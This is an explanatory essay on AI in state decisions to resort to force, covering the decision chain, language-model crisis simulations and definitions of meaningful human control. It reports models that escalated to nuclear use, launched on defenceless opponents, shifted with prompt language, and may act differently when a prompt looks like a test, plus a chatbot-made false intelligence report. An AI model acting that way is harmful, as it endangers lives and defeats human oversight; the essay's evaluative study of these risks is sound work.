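# Finding and Testing Where Humans Lose Control of AI-Assisted Decisions to Use Force

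## How states decide to use force, and where AI enters

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI), software that imitates some aspects of intelligent human behaviour, to search through intelligence, propose targets and simulate battles. Most of the public argument about this concerns weapons and targeting in wars that have already begun. A smaller group of researchers studies a state's earlier decision about whether to start using armed force, either in war or in a military intervention short of war. They call this a resort-to-force decision, and they want to know what happens to it when software supplies part of the information, forecasts or advice behind it.

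### Going to war and fighting one

International law has separate rules for starting a war and for fighting it. The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits states from resorting to force, with explicit exceptions such as self-defence. International humanitarian law regulates how they fight, including whom soldiers may attack and what precautions they must take. Moral philosophers in the just war tradition likewise distinguish *jus ad bellum*, the justice of going to war, from *jus in bello*, justice in fighting it. A state can satisfy one standard and violate the other, for example by bombing hospitals while lawfully defending itself. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) ask their fellow scholars of international politics to look beyond the battlefield to "AI in the war-room".

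Fighting a war involves many more decisions than starting one. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, President Trump gave the order to begin once, while US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026), a study of the people who fit AI into military organisations, explains that a system built to help decide whether to go to war would have few past cases to train on, that each new case typically involves a new enemy, and that the old cases may mislead in the new setting. Militaries constantly rehearse the conduct of war and revise their procedures as they learn. Governments also hold crisis exercises, but these cannot reproduce the particular adversary, allies and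 domestic mood of the next crisis.

The users are also few. A software company can show two versions of a screen to thousands of customers and compare the results, but the same test would produce little data with a president and a handful of advisers, who take their habits with them when they leave office. These users outrank the people who install the software and can overrule or dismiss them.

The decision to use force is also political. Civilian leaders usually make it, in a process that involves military staff, intelligence analysts, legal advisers and the institutions of democratic control. Their own citizens and other states expect them to justify it, sometimes for years afterwards. Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, published its findings in 2016.

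Müller and colleagues add that nobody can establish afterwards whether the advice was wrong. They contrast this with military codes, which have clearly failed if the enemy reads a message and acts on it. A government that strikes first because software classified troop movements as preparation for an attack will probably never learn whether the attack was coming. Their claim is slightly too strong, because some of the facts behind a decision can be checked. Inspectors in Iraq could look for the weapons stockpiles that the invading governments had cited, and did not find them, but they could not check what would have happened without the war.

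### The decision chain

A decision chain is the series of steps from receiving the first information to carrying out the order, together with the people and machines at each step. Governments arrange their chains differently, so the version below is generic.

| Step | What happens | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites, radar, intercepts and informants yield raw data about another state | Sensor operators, intelligence collectors, junior analysts |
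| Combining data | Staff match reports from different sources and look for patterns | Trained intelligence analysts |
| Assessment | Analysts judge what the other state is doing and what it may do next | Senior analysts, heads of agencies |
| Options | Planners draw up courses of action, including doing nothing, and estimate their consequences | Military planners, defence officials |
| Legal and political advice | Advisers examine whether an option is lawful and how allies, adversaries and voters would respond | Lawyers, diplomats, ministers, in some states legislators |
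| Authorisation | A leader or cabinet approves, refuses or asks for more | Heads of state or government, ministers |
| Transmission | The order passes down to the forces, with any conditions attached | Senior commanders, communications staff |
| Execution | Units carry out the order or abort it | Field commanders, crews, operators |

Real crises are less orderly. A leader may ask for options before analysts have finished the assessment, and lawyers may make the planners start again. The chain is also longer than what soldiers call the "kill chain", the sequence from identifying a target to destroying it. Craig Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI has vastly accelerated the kill chain. His claim is about fighting a war, so it applies mostly to the last row of the table.

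AI can enter well before that row. Müller and colleagues distinguish three levels of input by the human work the software takes over. At the lowest level, it does the work of junior staff by analysing data, for instance to detect enemy vehicles in an image. At the middle level, it does the work of trained analysts by finding patterns in an enemy's movements or communications. At the highest level, it does the work of senior analysts by producing probable scenarios from a broad range of data, perhaps with recommended courses of action. The lowest level roughly corresponds to sensing, the middle to combining data, and the highest to assessment and options.

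The output is harder to check at higher levels. An analyst who doubts that a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher can look at the photograph, but an official who doubts a forecast of an attack within the week can check it only against other forecasts and the underlying evidence. Some of that evidence may also have come from software. Errors at the lowest level also carry into the higher ones. If a program counts decoys as tanks, the pattern based on that count and the scenario based on the pattern will also be wrong, and the minister who reads the scenario may never see the photograph.

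AI can affect a decision to use force even if the leader never uses it. Erskine and Miller point out that it already does so indirectly, because agencies use it to collect and analyse intelligence. They expect it to contribute more directly in future.

### Automated self-defence and decision support

That contribution could take either of two forms. One is automated self-defence, in which a machine chooses and carries out a response that itself amounts to a resort to force. Erskine and Miller give two examples: an automatic reply to a cyberattack, and encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that escalate without anyone intending it. In such cases the software performs every step from assessment to execution, and the human decision is made earlier, by whoever deployed the machine and set its rules.

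In a policy brief in Erskine's 2025 report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the University of Virginia legal scholar Ashley Deeks considers how such a system might start a war by mistake. Its developers may have trained it poorly, another state may have poisoned its data, or two AI systems may interact in ways that neither side intended. In one of her scenarios, an underwater vehicle cannot interpret a warning shot that would have given a human captain pause, so the escalation continues. These are scenarios for legal analysis, and no such war has yet occurred.

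A decision-support system, by contrast, informs or recommends while a person formally decides, even if some other human jobs in the chain disappear. It may be a program that ranks threats, a model that forecasts an adversary's next move, or a chatbot that an analyst consults while drafting a report.

Three common phrases describe that person's role. With a human *in* the loop, the system takes no action unless a person initiates it. With a human *on* the loop, the system can act by itself while a person watches and can abort. With the human *out of* the loop, the system runs without supervision once someone has set it up. Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition, whereas automated self-defence leaves people on the loop at best.

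Governments have made many promises to keep humans in the loop, most of them about nuclear weapons. The United States has pledged to do so for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions on nuclear use. Two years later, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached a broader agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

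A promise of this kind settles who gives the order, but not how much of the reasoning behind it came from a machine, or whether the person giving it could tell. Erskine and Miller also doubt that there will be a single loop. The American intelligence community consists of 18 organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build its own AI systems, so a president could face competing machine-generated assessments during a crisis. In Erskine's report, the sociologist Jenny Davis argues that the humans in the loop should be experts, such as senior officers and intelligence specialists, because people with mainly technical training cannot judge what a recommendation to use force would mean.

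International rules on military AI have so far focused more on the battlefield than on the decision to use force. The political declaration that 51 countries had signed by November 2023 discusses weapons systems and refers to humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported in Seoul in 2024 goes somewhat further by listing a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI and mentioning the UN Charter, but it is not binding.

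### Four complications

Erskine and Miller organise the expected difficulties under four headings, which they call complications:

1. Machines that displace human judgement do not deliberate, fear or hold back as people do, so conflicts may escalate unintentionally, and deterrence, which assumes a human adversary, may fail.
2. People show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, and may lose their own expertise and judgement through disuse.
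3. Because machine-learning systems are opaque, a state may be unable to explain its decision to go to war, which would damage the legitimacy of that decision at home and abroad.
4. AI changes the organisations that adopt it, including their structures and chains of command, and may either improve or degrade the way they decide.

Some researchers on the same project see more promise in the technology. The philosopher Karina Vold argues that decision support could strengthen commanders' reasoning by narrowing and ranking their options and by offsetting fatigue. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes suggest that in a nuclear crisis AI might help leaders recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear. They base this view on thought experiments about episodes such as the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, so the evidence for it is no stronger than the evidence for the warnings. Hardly anyone outside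 government has been able to observe leaders using such systems in a real decision about war.

### What is known, and what is projection

Erskine and Miller describe the direct use of AI in resort-to-force decisions as imminent and inevitable, but concede that their proposal "remains speculative". They base this prediction on the spread of AI through medicine, aviation and criminal justice, states' fear of falling behind, and technology companies' new willingness to sell to the military. Their examples of existing use are weak evidence. The consultancy Rhombus Power has reportedly tested using AI to predict adversaries' military aggression, which does bear on resort to force. Contractors working with US special forces built a tool to predict Taliban attacks, but those attacks were part of a war already under way.

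Reports from 2026 add some evidence, but they don't establish whether AI influenced the decision to attack Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military used Claude, Anthropic's large language model (a system that generates text by statistical prediction), for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios against Iran. The Soufan Center (2026) places this work in the lead-up to the strikes, while *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) places it during them. A simulation before the first strike could have informed the decision to attack, or it could have only helped plan an attack the president had already chosen. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the system, and that Claude also played a part in the raid that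 captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

The evidence is better for targeting, where American forces used the Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and command. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that such systems serve mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He said they do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success. A leader deciding whether to go to war has to answer that question.

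In the closest public case to AI contributing to a new use of force, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN revealed the case that September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The report said that a Chinese vessel in the region was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship and military planes were in the air, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials looked harder at the report only just before the operation. An analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and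 US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

China was not a party to the war with Iran, so boarding the ship could have started a separate conflict. The false identification arose early in the chain, during an analyst's work, and people caught it just before the boarding would have gone ahead. Even so, this was a military operation against one ship, which is quite different from a leader deciding whether to start a war.

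None of these accounts shows an AI system advising a head of government to go to war. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, since governments keep such deliberations secret. Concern about AI's role in the decision itself, as opposed to the intelligence behind it, therefore rests on projection, and evaluators would have to examine these systems before a record of failures exists. In Erskine's report, the ethicist Neil Renic considers it "likely impossible" to test such systems against all the scenarios they may encounter, so evaluators would have to choose what to test.

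## Why AI for these decisions cannot be tested in every situation

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, says in one sentence of his closing recommendations that AI for decisions to use force cannot be tested in every situation, and he does not try to prove it. Taken literally, the same is true of almost any complicated machine. Nobody has flown an airliner through every combination of weather, weight and mechanical fault, yet regulators certify airliners and passengers are right to trust them. The claim matters for decisions about war only if it means that no feasible sample of tests could, by itself, justify relying on the AI. Renic doesn't argue for that, but software engineers, statisticians and scholars of international politics have supplied most of the parts of an argument for it, some much stronger than others.

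### Too many combinations

Suppose twenty factors describe a crisis, such as the adversary, its nuclear status, the quality of the satellite images and the time left to respond. If each factor can take three values, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible situations. A computer that ran one test per second would need 110 years to test them all. Faster computers would shorten that, but somebody also has to judge whether each answer was acceptable. An expert who spent a minute on each answer would need more than 6,600 years.

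Software engineers have long worked around this with pairwise testing, in which they choose tests so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Twenty factors with three values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, for a total of 1,710. A single test covers 190 of these combinations, so the theoretical minimum is nine tests, and a few dozen are ample in practice. The method works well on ordinary software because one or two conditions are enough to trigger most of its faults.

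Testing combinations of only a few factors at a time can miss any fault that depends on more factors than that. Four factors with three possible values each have 81 combinations, and two dozen tests can try at most 24 of them. This method also covers only the factors that somebody thought to list. How much these gaps matter depends on the software, and there is now some evidence for large language models.

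### Crisis simulations with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), language models ran invented nations that interacted with one another. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Removing the nations' stated goals from the instructions significantly reduced violent actions by GPT-3.5, but none of the researchers' changes to the instructions had a statistically significant effect on GPT-4. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that when models were asked for written advice in a naval crisis, rewording the question or asking it again could change the decision.

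Those models are obsolete, but newer ones are also sensitive to their instructions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, both sides declared an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games (329 turns in total), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

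GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the setting. Without a deadline it held back, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline it won six of eight. Its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175, which stands for nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond an explicit threat of a strategic nuclear strike. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only because random accidents built into the simulation moved its choices up the scale. Twelve games is a small sample, and Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, an evaluator who had run only the games without deadlines would have picked GPT-5.2 as the safe model.

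Touchent (2026) varied the language of the question in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Nine models advised a fictional state that had nuclear weapons and faced an opponent with none, so it could launch without fear of retaliation. Each model chose the final move after nine scripted rounds of escalation, with its side losing, level or comfortably ahead. Touchent ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often four of the models launched in English and in Japanese.

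| Model | Losing | Level | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

The effect of Japanese depends on both the model and the state of the contest, so a pairwise test plan could easily miss this three-way interaction. Few planners would have listed language as a factor at all. Touchent also found that an apparently harmless instruction made a large difference. When Claude Sonnet's side was ahead, telling it in English to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When it was told, still in English, to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

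Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran the largest of these experiments. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's role. Eight models answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. For three models, this share rose when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. When a model was given the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases.

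Models have behaved more calmly in other set-ups. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations of real-world crises. The models made choices similar to people's in the first rounds but diverged later, and they justified their choices mainly by appealing to stability and cooperation. Payne's players behaved very differently. The design of the exercise probably explains much of the difference. Touchent's instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) also criticises existing benchmarks for reducing the number of actors, often to two, or for treating a crisis as a static prediction task.

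These numbers do not estimate what a model would advise a real government. Most of the choices are about whether to escalate a confrontation already under way, and only some are decisions to start using force. No human adviser or leader reviews the model's answer before it takes effect. Models may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The game framing may make a model more reckless than it would be in a real crisis, while signs of a safety test may make it more careful, and an evaluator cannot be sure which is happening.

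### How many trials would be enough

An evaluator who cannot test every situation could test a random sample, as a pollster samples voters. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of the situations where it will be used, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials in total if the system fails once.

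There are far fewer historical cases. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic dataset, counts 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. The International Crisis Behavior project counts roughly 500 international crises since 1918. Lists of lesser military disputes include a few thousand, but many are minor incidents such as the seizure of a fishing boat. If a system judged all 500 crises correctly, evaluators could conclude only that its failure rate was below about 0.6%. Even that would require them to keep the crises out of its training data, which is hardly possible for a language model trained on much of the internet.

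And 1 in 1,000 is a modest target. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would call it weak assurance. In commercial aircraft, catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with no other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without one. Showing that a system meets the aircraft standard by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even a thousand copies running continuously would need more than a century. Two 1993 papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, reached the same conclusion about life-critical software.

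The comparison with aircraft is arguably unfair to a machine that a government consults only a few times a decade, because people make such decisions so poorly. Renic himself writes that belligerents have always overestimated their chances of victory, and that in 2022 both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. If leaders get one in five of these decisions wrong, about 15 trials without an error would be enough to show that a machine does better. This objection is much weaker for a warning system that classifies ten suspicious movements a day, because a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce three or four false alarms a year. In Erskine's report, Deeks adds that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so states should hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people.

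Simulation can produce as many trials as anyone wants, but the formula counts only independent trials. Each model in the experiment by Jensen and colleagues gave 47,570 answers. Answers to different versions of one scenario tend to resemble each other, so the researchers treat the scenario as their unit of analysis. That makes *n* 151, and even flawless answers would have shown only that a model's failure rate was below about 2%. This bound holds only if the 151 scenarios are a random sample of the crises that will actually occur.

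### New enemies

Nobody can draw a test sample that fully represents the situations in which AI will help people decide whether to use force. Tests of car brakes come fairly close to representing future driving, since next year's roads will be much like this year's, but the next decision to use force may concern an enemy unlike any in the records.

Machine-learning systems often perform badly when conditions change. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) discusses brittleness, a rapid loss of performance in conditions outside the training data, including differences that a person would consider irrelevant. For example, a targeting model that learned in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A less obvious problem can arise when developers train a system on many environments but keep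 checking and adjusting it in only one, such as temperate Europe. They may unintentionally make it worse in the others. These examples concern weapons and battlefield decisions, for which a military can gather the missing data, for instance by photographing a desert. It has no way to collect examples of a war that two particular states have never fought.

Renic asks what good data would look like. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and the meaning can change during a single war. Software that predicts military outcomes would have correctly forecast NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011, which was never in doubt, but the country disintegrated afterwards. If the training data record Libya as a success, the software will learn to recommend more wars like it.

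This part of the argument is weaker for the early steps in the decision chain. Missile launchers look much the same from one crisis to the next, and most armies need fuel and field hospitals before they can invade. Evaluators can use thousands of labelled examples to test software that looks for these things, but they have no comparable set of examples for software that forecasts what a government intends or how a war would end.

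### No answer key

Even with a representative set of crises, evaluators would need to know the right answer to each one. For decisions about war they often cannot, because, as Müller and colleagues point out, nobody can know what would have happened if a different choice had been made. Jensen and colleagues therefore supply no correct answers. Seven of their eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers could not tell whether this was prejudice or sound strategy, since the best course may differ from one state to another.

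Evaluators can still learn a good deal from testing. A model that changes its advice when someone repeats a question is unlikely to be right every time, so the 43% agreement rate counts against these models whatever the correct answers are. Evaluators can also check some claims, such as what a ship is carrying, and identify advice that is indefensible on any view. When their side was already well ahead, six of Touchent's nine models launched nuclear weapons at a defenceless opponent in more than half of their English runs. These checks can expose a bad system, but a system could pass them all and still give poor advice about whether to go to war.

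### Opponents, updates and rival machines

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that failures occur at random. An adversary who discovers an input that makes the system fail can supply it on purpose, so a flaw that would appear once in 10,000 random trials may appear the first time the system faces that adversary.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, Jensen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5, and Touchent tested Sonnet 4.6, all in papers from the first eight months of 2026. A result for one version may not hold for the next. A government can freeze a version and repeat the tests whenever it upgrades, and in Erskine's report the engineers Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams recommend deciding in advance which events should trigger a new risk assessment. These measures deal with changes in the software better than with changes in the world, which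 can degrade a system's performance without its operators noticing.

Two systems can also cause a failure that neither would cause alone. In Deeks's warning-shot scenario, two states, A and B, have separately built and tested fleets of armed underwater vehicles. State A's vehicles approach State B's and examine them with active sonar. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, as their developers trained them to. State A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and State B's vehicles, which defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, sink them with missiles. The two states would then have resorted to force without any leader choosing to. Every vehicle behaved as its owner intended, so neither state would have found a fault by testing its own fleet.

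Payne's games provide a similar example with actual results. In a scenario about an alliance under pressure, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, which is 125 on the scale. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against Claude, the conflict reached 575, well past the threshold of 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons. A game between Claude and Gemini reached 850. A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have seen none of this escalation.

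Deeks suggests that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, test their systems with and against one another. This is practical because five countries with one system each would have only ten pairings to test. But the most important pairings are with rivals, who will not lend their systems. A simulation of a rival's system would reproduce only what intelligence agencies already know about it.

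### Too few deciders

Testing the software alone leaves out the person who reads its output. When that person is the US president, evaluators cannot recruit a sample, because only 45 people have ever held the office, so researchers use stand-ins. For one study in Erskine's report, the army officer and political scientist Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI during an escalating crisis. These officers are closer to the decision than students, but they do not have a president's responsibility and may not share a president's habits. Exercises with human participants have the same limit. The shortage of suitable participants is worst at the authorisation step, whereas intelligence agencies employ thousands of analysts and can properly test how they use a system.

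### What other methods can add

Aircraft makers have the same problem but still produce safe aircraft, because they do not rely on testing alone. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, engineers first examine a system's design and construction until they are confident that it contains few or no faults. Someone who is 95% confident of this, and then sees *n* hours without a failure, can expect about 10*n* more hours without one. The manufacturer also introduces the system gradually. Ten thousand hours of testing can support 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, when few aircraft are flying, and the experience from that year supports further operation in the next.

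Neither step is possible for decisions about war. The initial confidence comes from understanding how the software works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for machine learning, whose inner workings are opaque. Even if the tenfold reduction carried over, 300 of the 3,000 clean trials would still be needed, three times the number of interstate wars on record. Gradual introduction requires many uses, but governments rarely decide whether to go to war.

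Governments could instead restrict what the system does. Developers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which the car may drive itself. An intelligence agency could likewise let a program count vehicles in satellite images of one region but forbid it to forecast an attack. In Erskine's report, the political scientist Benjamin Zala proposes similar limits for nuclear early warning. He would restrict what governments use AI-assisted warning data for, and give priority to tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack or verifying arms control agreements. Restricting the task is the most promising alternative because a narrow task involves fewer factors, has more past examples and produces answers that someone can check. However, conditions may leave the permitted range during a crisis, when officials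 under pressure may keep using the system anyway.

Simulation lets evaluators rehearse events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Payne's games show that it is good at finding failures. But how often failures occur in a simulation depends on how the designers set it up, so simulations give poor estimates of how often failures will happen in practice.

Formal verification is the only method that covers every case. Engineers write down mathematically what a program must do and prove that it does so for every input their model allows. They might prove that a program never passes on an order to fire without two human authorisations. But such a proof requires an exact statement of correct behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one for judging an adversary's intentions.

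A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim down into smaller ones until each rests on something that people have measured or proved. For a warning system, the main claim might be that the government will not start a war because of a false alarm. That would depend on one claim about how often the software raises false alarms and another about how reliably people catch them. Breaking the claim down this way shows where evidence is missing, although it adds no new evidence.

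Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing as little trust as possible in a system's AI and surrounding it with simpler components that catch its errors. Those components must be able to recognise an error. No simple program can recognise bad advice about going to war, so a person usually checks the advice instead.

Testing is still necessary because it is the easiest way to find out that a system is bad, and results like Touchent's are reason enough to keep a model away from such decisions. But good test results alone cannot show that a system is safe. Using it also requires evidence that people will catch its mistakes, so Renic wants evaluators to look for the points in the decision chain where people can no longer do so.

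## What meaningful human control requires

To find where people can no longer catch a machine's mistakes, evaluators need a definition of control that a real system could fail to meet. The usual phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from a campaign about weapons, and the campaigners deliberately left its meaning open.

### From weapons to advice

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But under the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its sensors alone, provided its software assessed the legal rules properly. In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 pointed out the contradiction in *Killer Robots* and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group wanted a person to have adequate information about each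 attack, start it with a deliberate action and answer for the result.

That November it took the phrase to the United Nations talks on conventional weapons in Geneva. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), it argued that no state would defend a weapon that roams freely and kills without reporting back. It also argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not control the weapon. Delegates had to decide where between these extremes control stops being meaningful. Human Rights Watch (2016) saw emerging agreement among states that meaningful control should be central to the talks.

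As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, people dropped the last three words. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the shortened phrase could mean control over a weapon, over its selection and engagement of targets, or over each attack. A commander who decides when to switch a weapon on controls the weapon, but may not control which targets it selects and engages, or each attack.

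Article 36 (2016) later listed four elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information about the goal, the technology and the surroundings
- timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene
- a framework of accountability

The group left governments to negotiate the threshold for each. All of this concerned weapons used in war, so applying it to a program that advises a government on whether to start a war requires a more general account of control.

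### The main definitions

The most detailed account comes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They build on a theory of when people control their own actions. An agoraphobic man may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house. He recognises a reason to act, but his behaviour does not respond to it, so he lacks the kind of control that responsibility requires. The philosophers apply this idea to whole systems of people, software and machines, and set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

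Tracking means that the system is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". A system that gets the right answer meets this condition only if it would have behaved differently had the facts or the reasons been different. For example, software that checks a target for children must report them if they are there and not if they aren't, and the attack must then depend on what the commander's moral reasons require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The language model in Touchent's simulations that launched nuclear weapons far more often in English than in Japanese also responded to something irrelevant. It fails tracking because the language of a question has no bearing on whether to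 launch.

Tracing means being able to trace what the system does back to at least one designer or user who has a proper moral understanding of it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides this into two requirements: the person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for what it does.

Tracking and tracing are in some ways undemanding. The relevant reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's. Control also does not guarantee a good decision, since a leader who wants conquest could have complete control.

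Kozlovski raises the harder problem that the relevant reasons may not favour a single option, as must often happen in decisions to resort to force. If a government could reasonably either strike or wait, an evaluator cannot tell from the advice "wait" whether the software responded to the reasons or, in effect, chose at random. Tracking is therefore easier to test when the reasons clearly favour one option, for example when a supposed attack on a radar screen turns out to be a flock of birds.

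*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), by a group at the Dutch research organisation TNO, offers a simpler rule: humans must be able to make all moral decisions and machines must make none. A moral decision is one that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, even if the effect comes much later in the chain. People need enough time, information and awareness of the situation to make these decisions. They can exercise control in advance, when they have longer to think, or in real time, when they know more about the circumstances. The paper is mainly about conduct in war, though it also cites a 24-stage account of the chain that begins with the political decision to fight.

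This rule is too broad. Read strictly, it would forbid most decision support, because even a program that sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile affects human lives before any officer looks at the screen. Yet van Diggelen and colleagues allow software to help people analyse courses of action, and they concede that distinguishing between making a moral decision and carrying one out requires expert judgement.

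Boardman and Butcher, in a 2019 paper for NATO's research organisation, define control as people's ability to make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. This definition is the easiest of the four to turn into a test, because an evaluator can measure time and observe effects.

The United States avoids the word "control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This flexibility is useful because a gun that defends a ship against missiles in open water needs less supervision than an armed drone over a city. Article 36 prefers "meaningful" because it is a general standard that does not shift with context, but admits that either adjective is vague until someone defines its elements. For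 decisions about going to war, the directive's bigger limitation is that it covers weapons, not programs that advise a president. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the category of autonomous weapons is in dispute.

### When a human is formally in charge

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that decision support does not automatically satisfy the demand for human control just because a person takes the final decision. One reason for having a person there is to act as a fail-safe by noticing when the machine is wrong. A person who has no time to check, too much to read or superiors who reward quick approval cannot do this.

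They begin with a rule that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021. It requires that people can assess whether a weapon will attack only legitimate military targets, and can intervene if necessary. Decision-support software doesn't fire at anything, so the danger lies in what it leads people to believe. Amoroso and colleagues therefore write a parallel rule, under which decision-makers must be in a position to do four things:

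1. assess whether what the system claims to have detected is true
2. form a considered and well-informed judgement of its recommendations
3. evaluate the likely consequences of acting on them
4. filter its information and advice

Amoroso and colleagues discuss two cases. The first, Israel's reported use of targeting software in Gaza, concerns fighting a war. The second, nuclear early warning, bears directly on resort to force. A missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters of using AI for early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders must also spend time checking the alarm, which may use up the time that AI saves. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake about the facts can excuse a state that retaliates against an attack that never happened.

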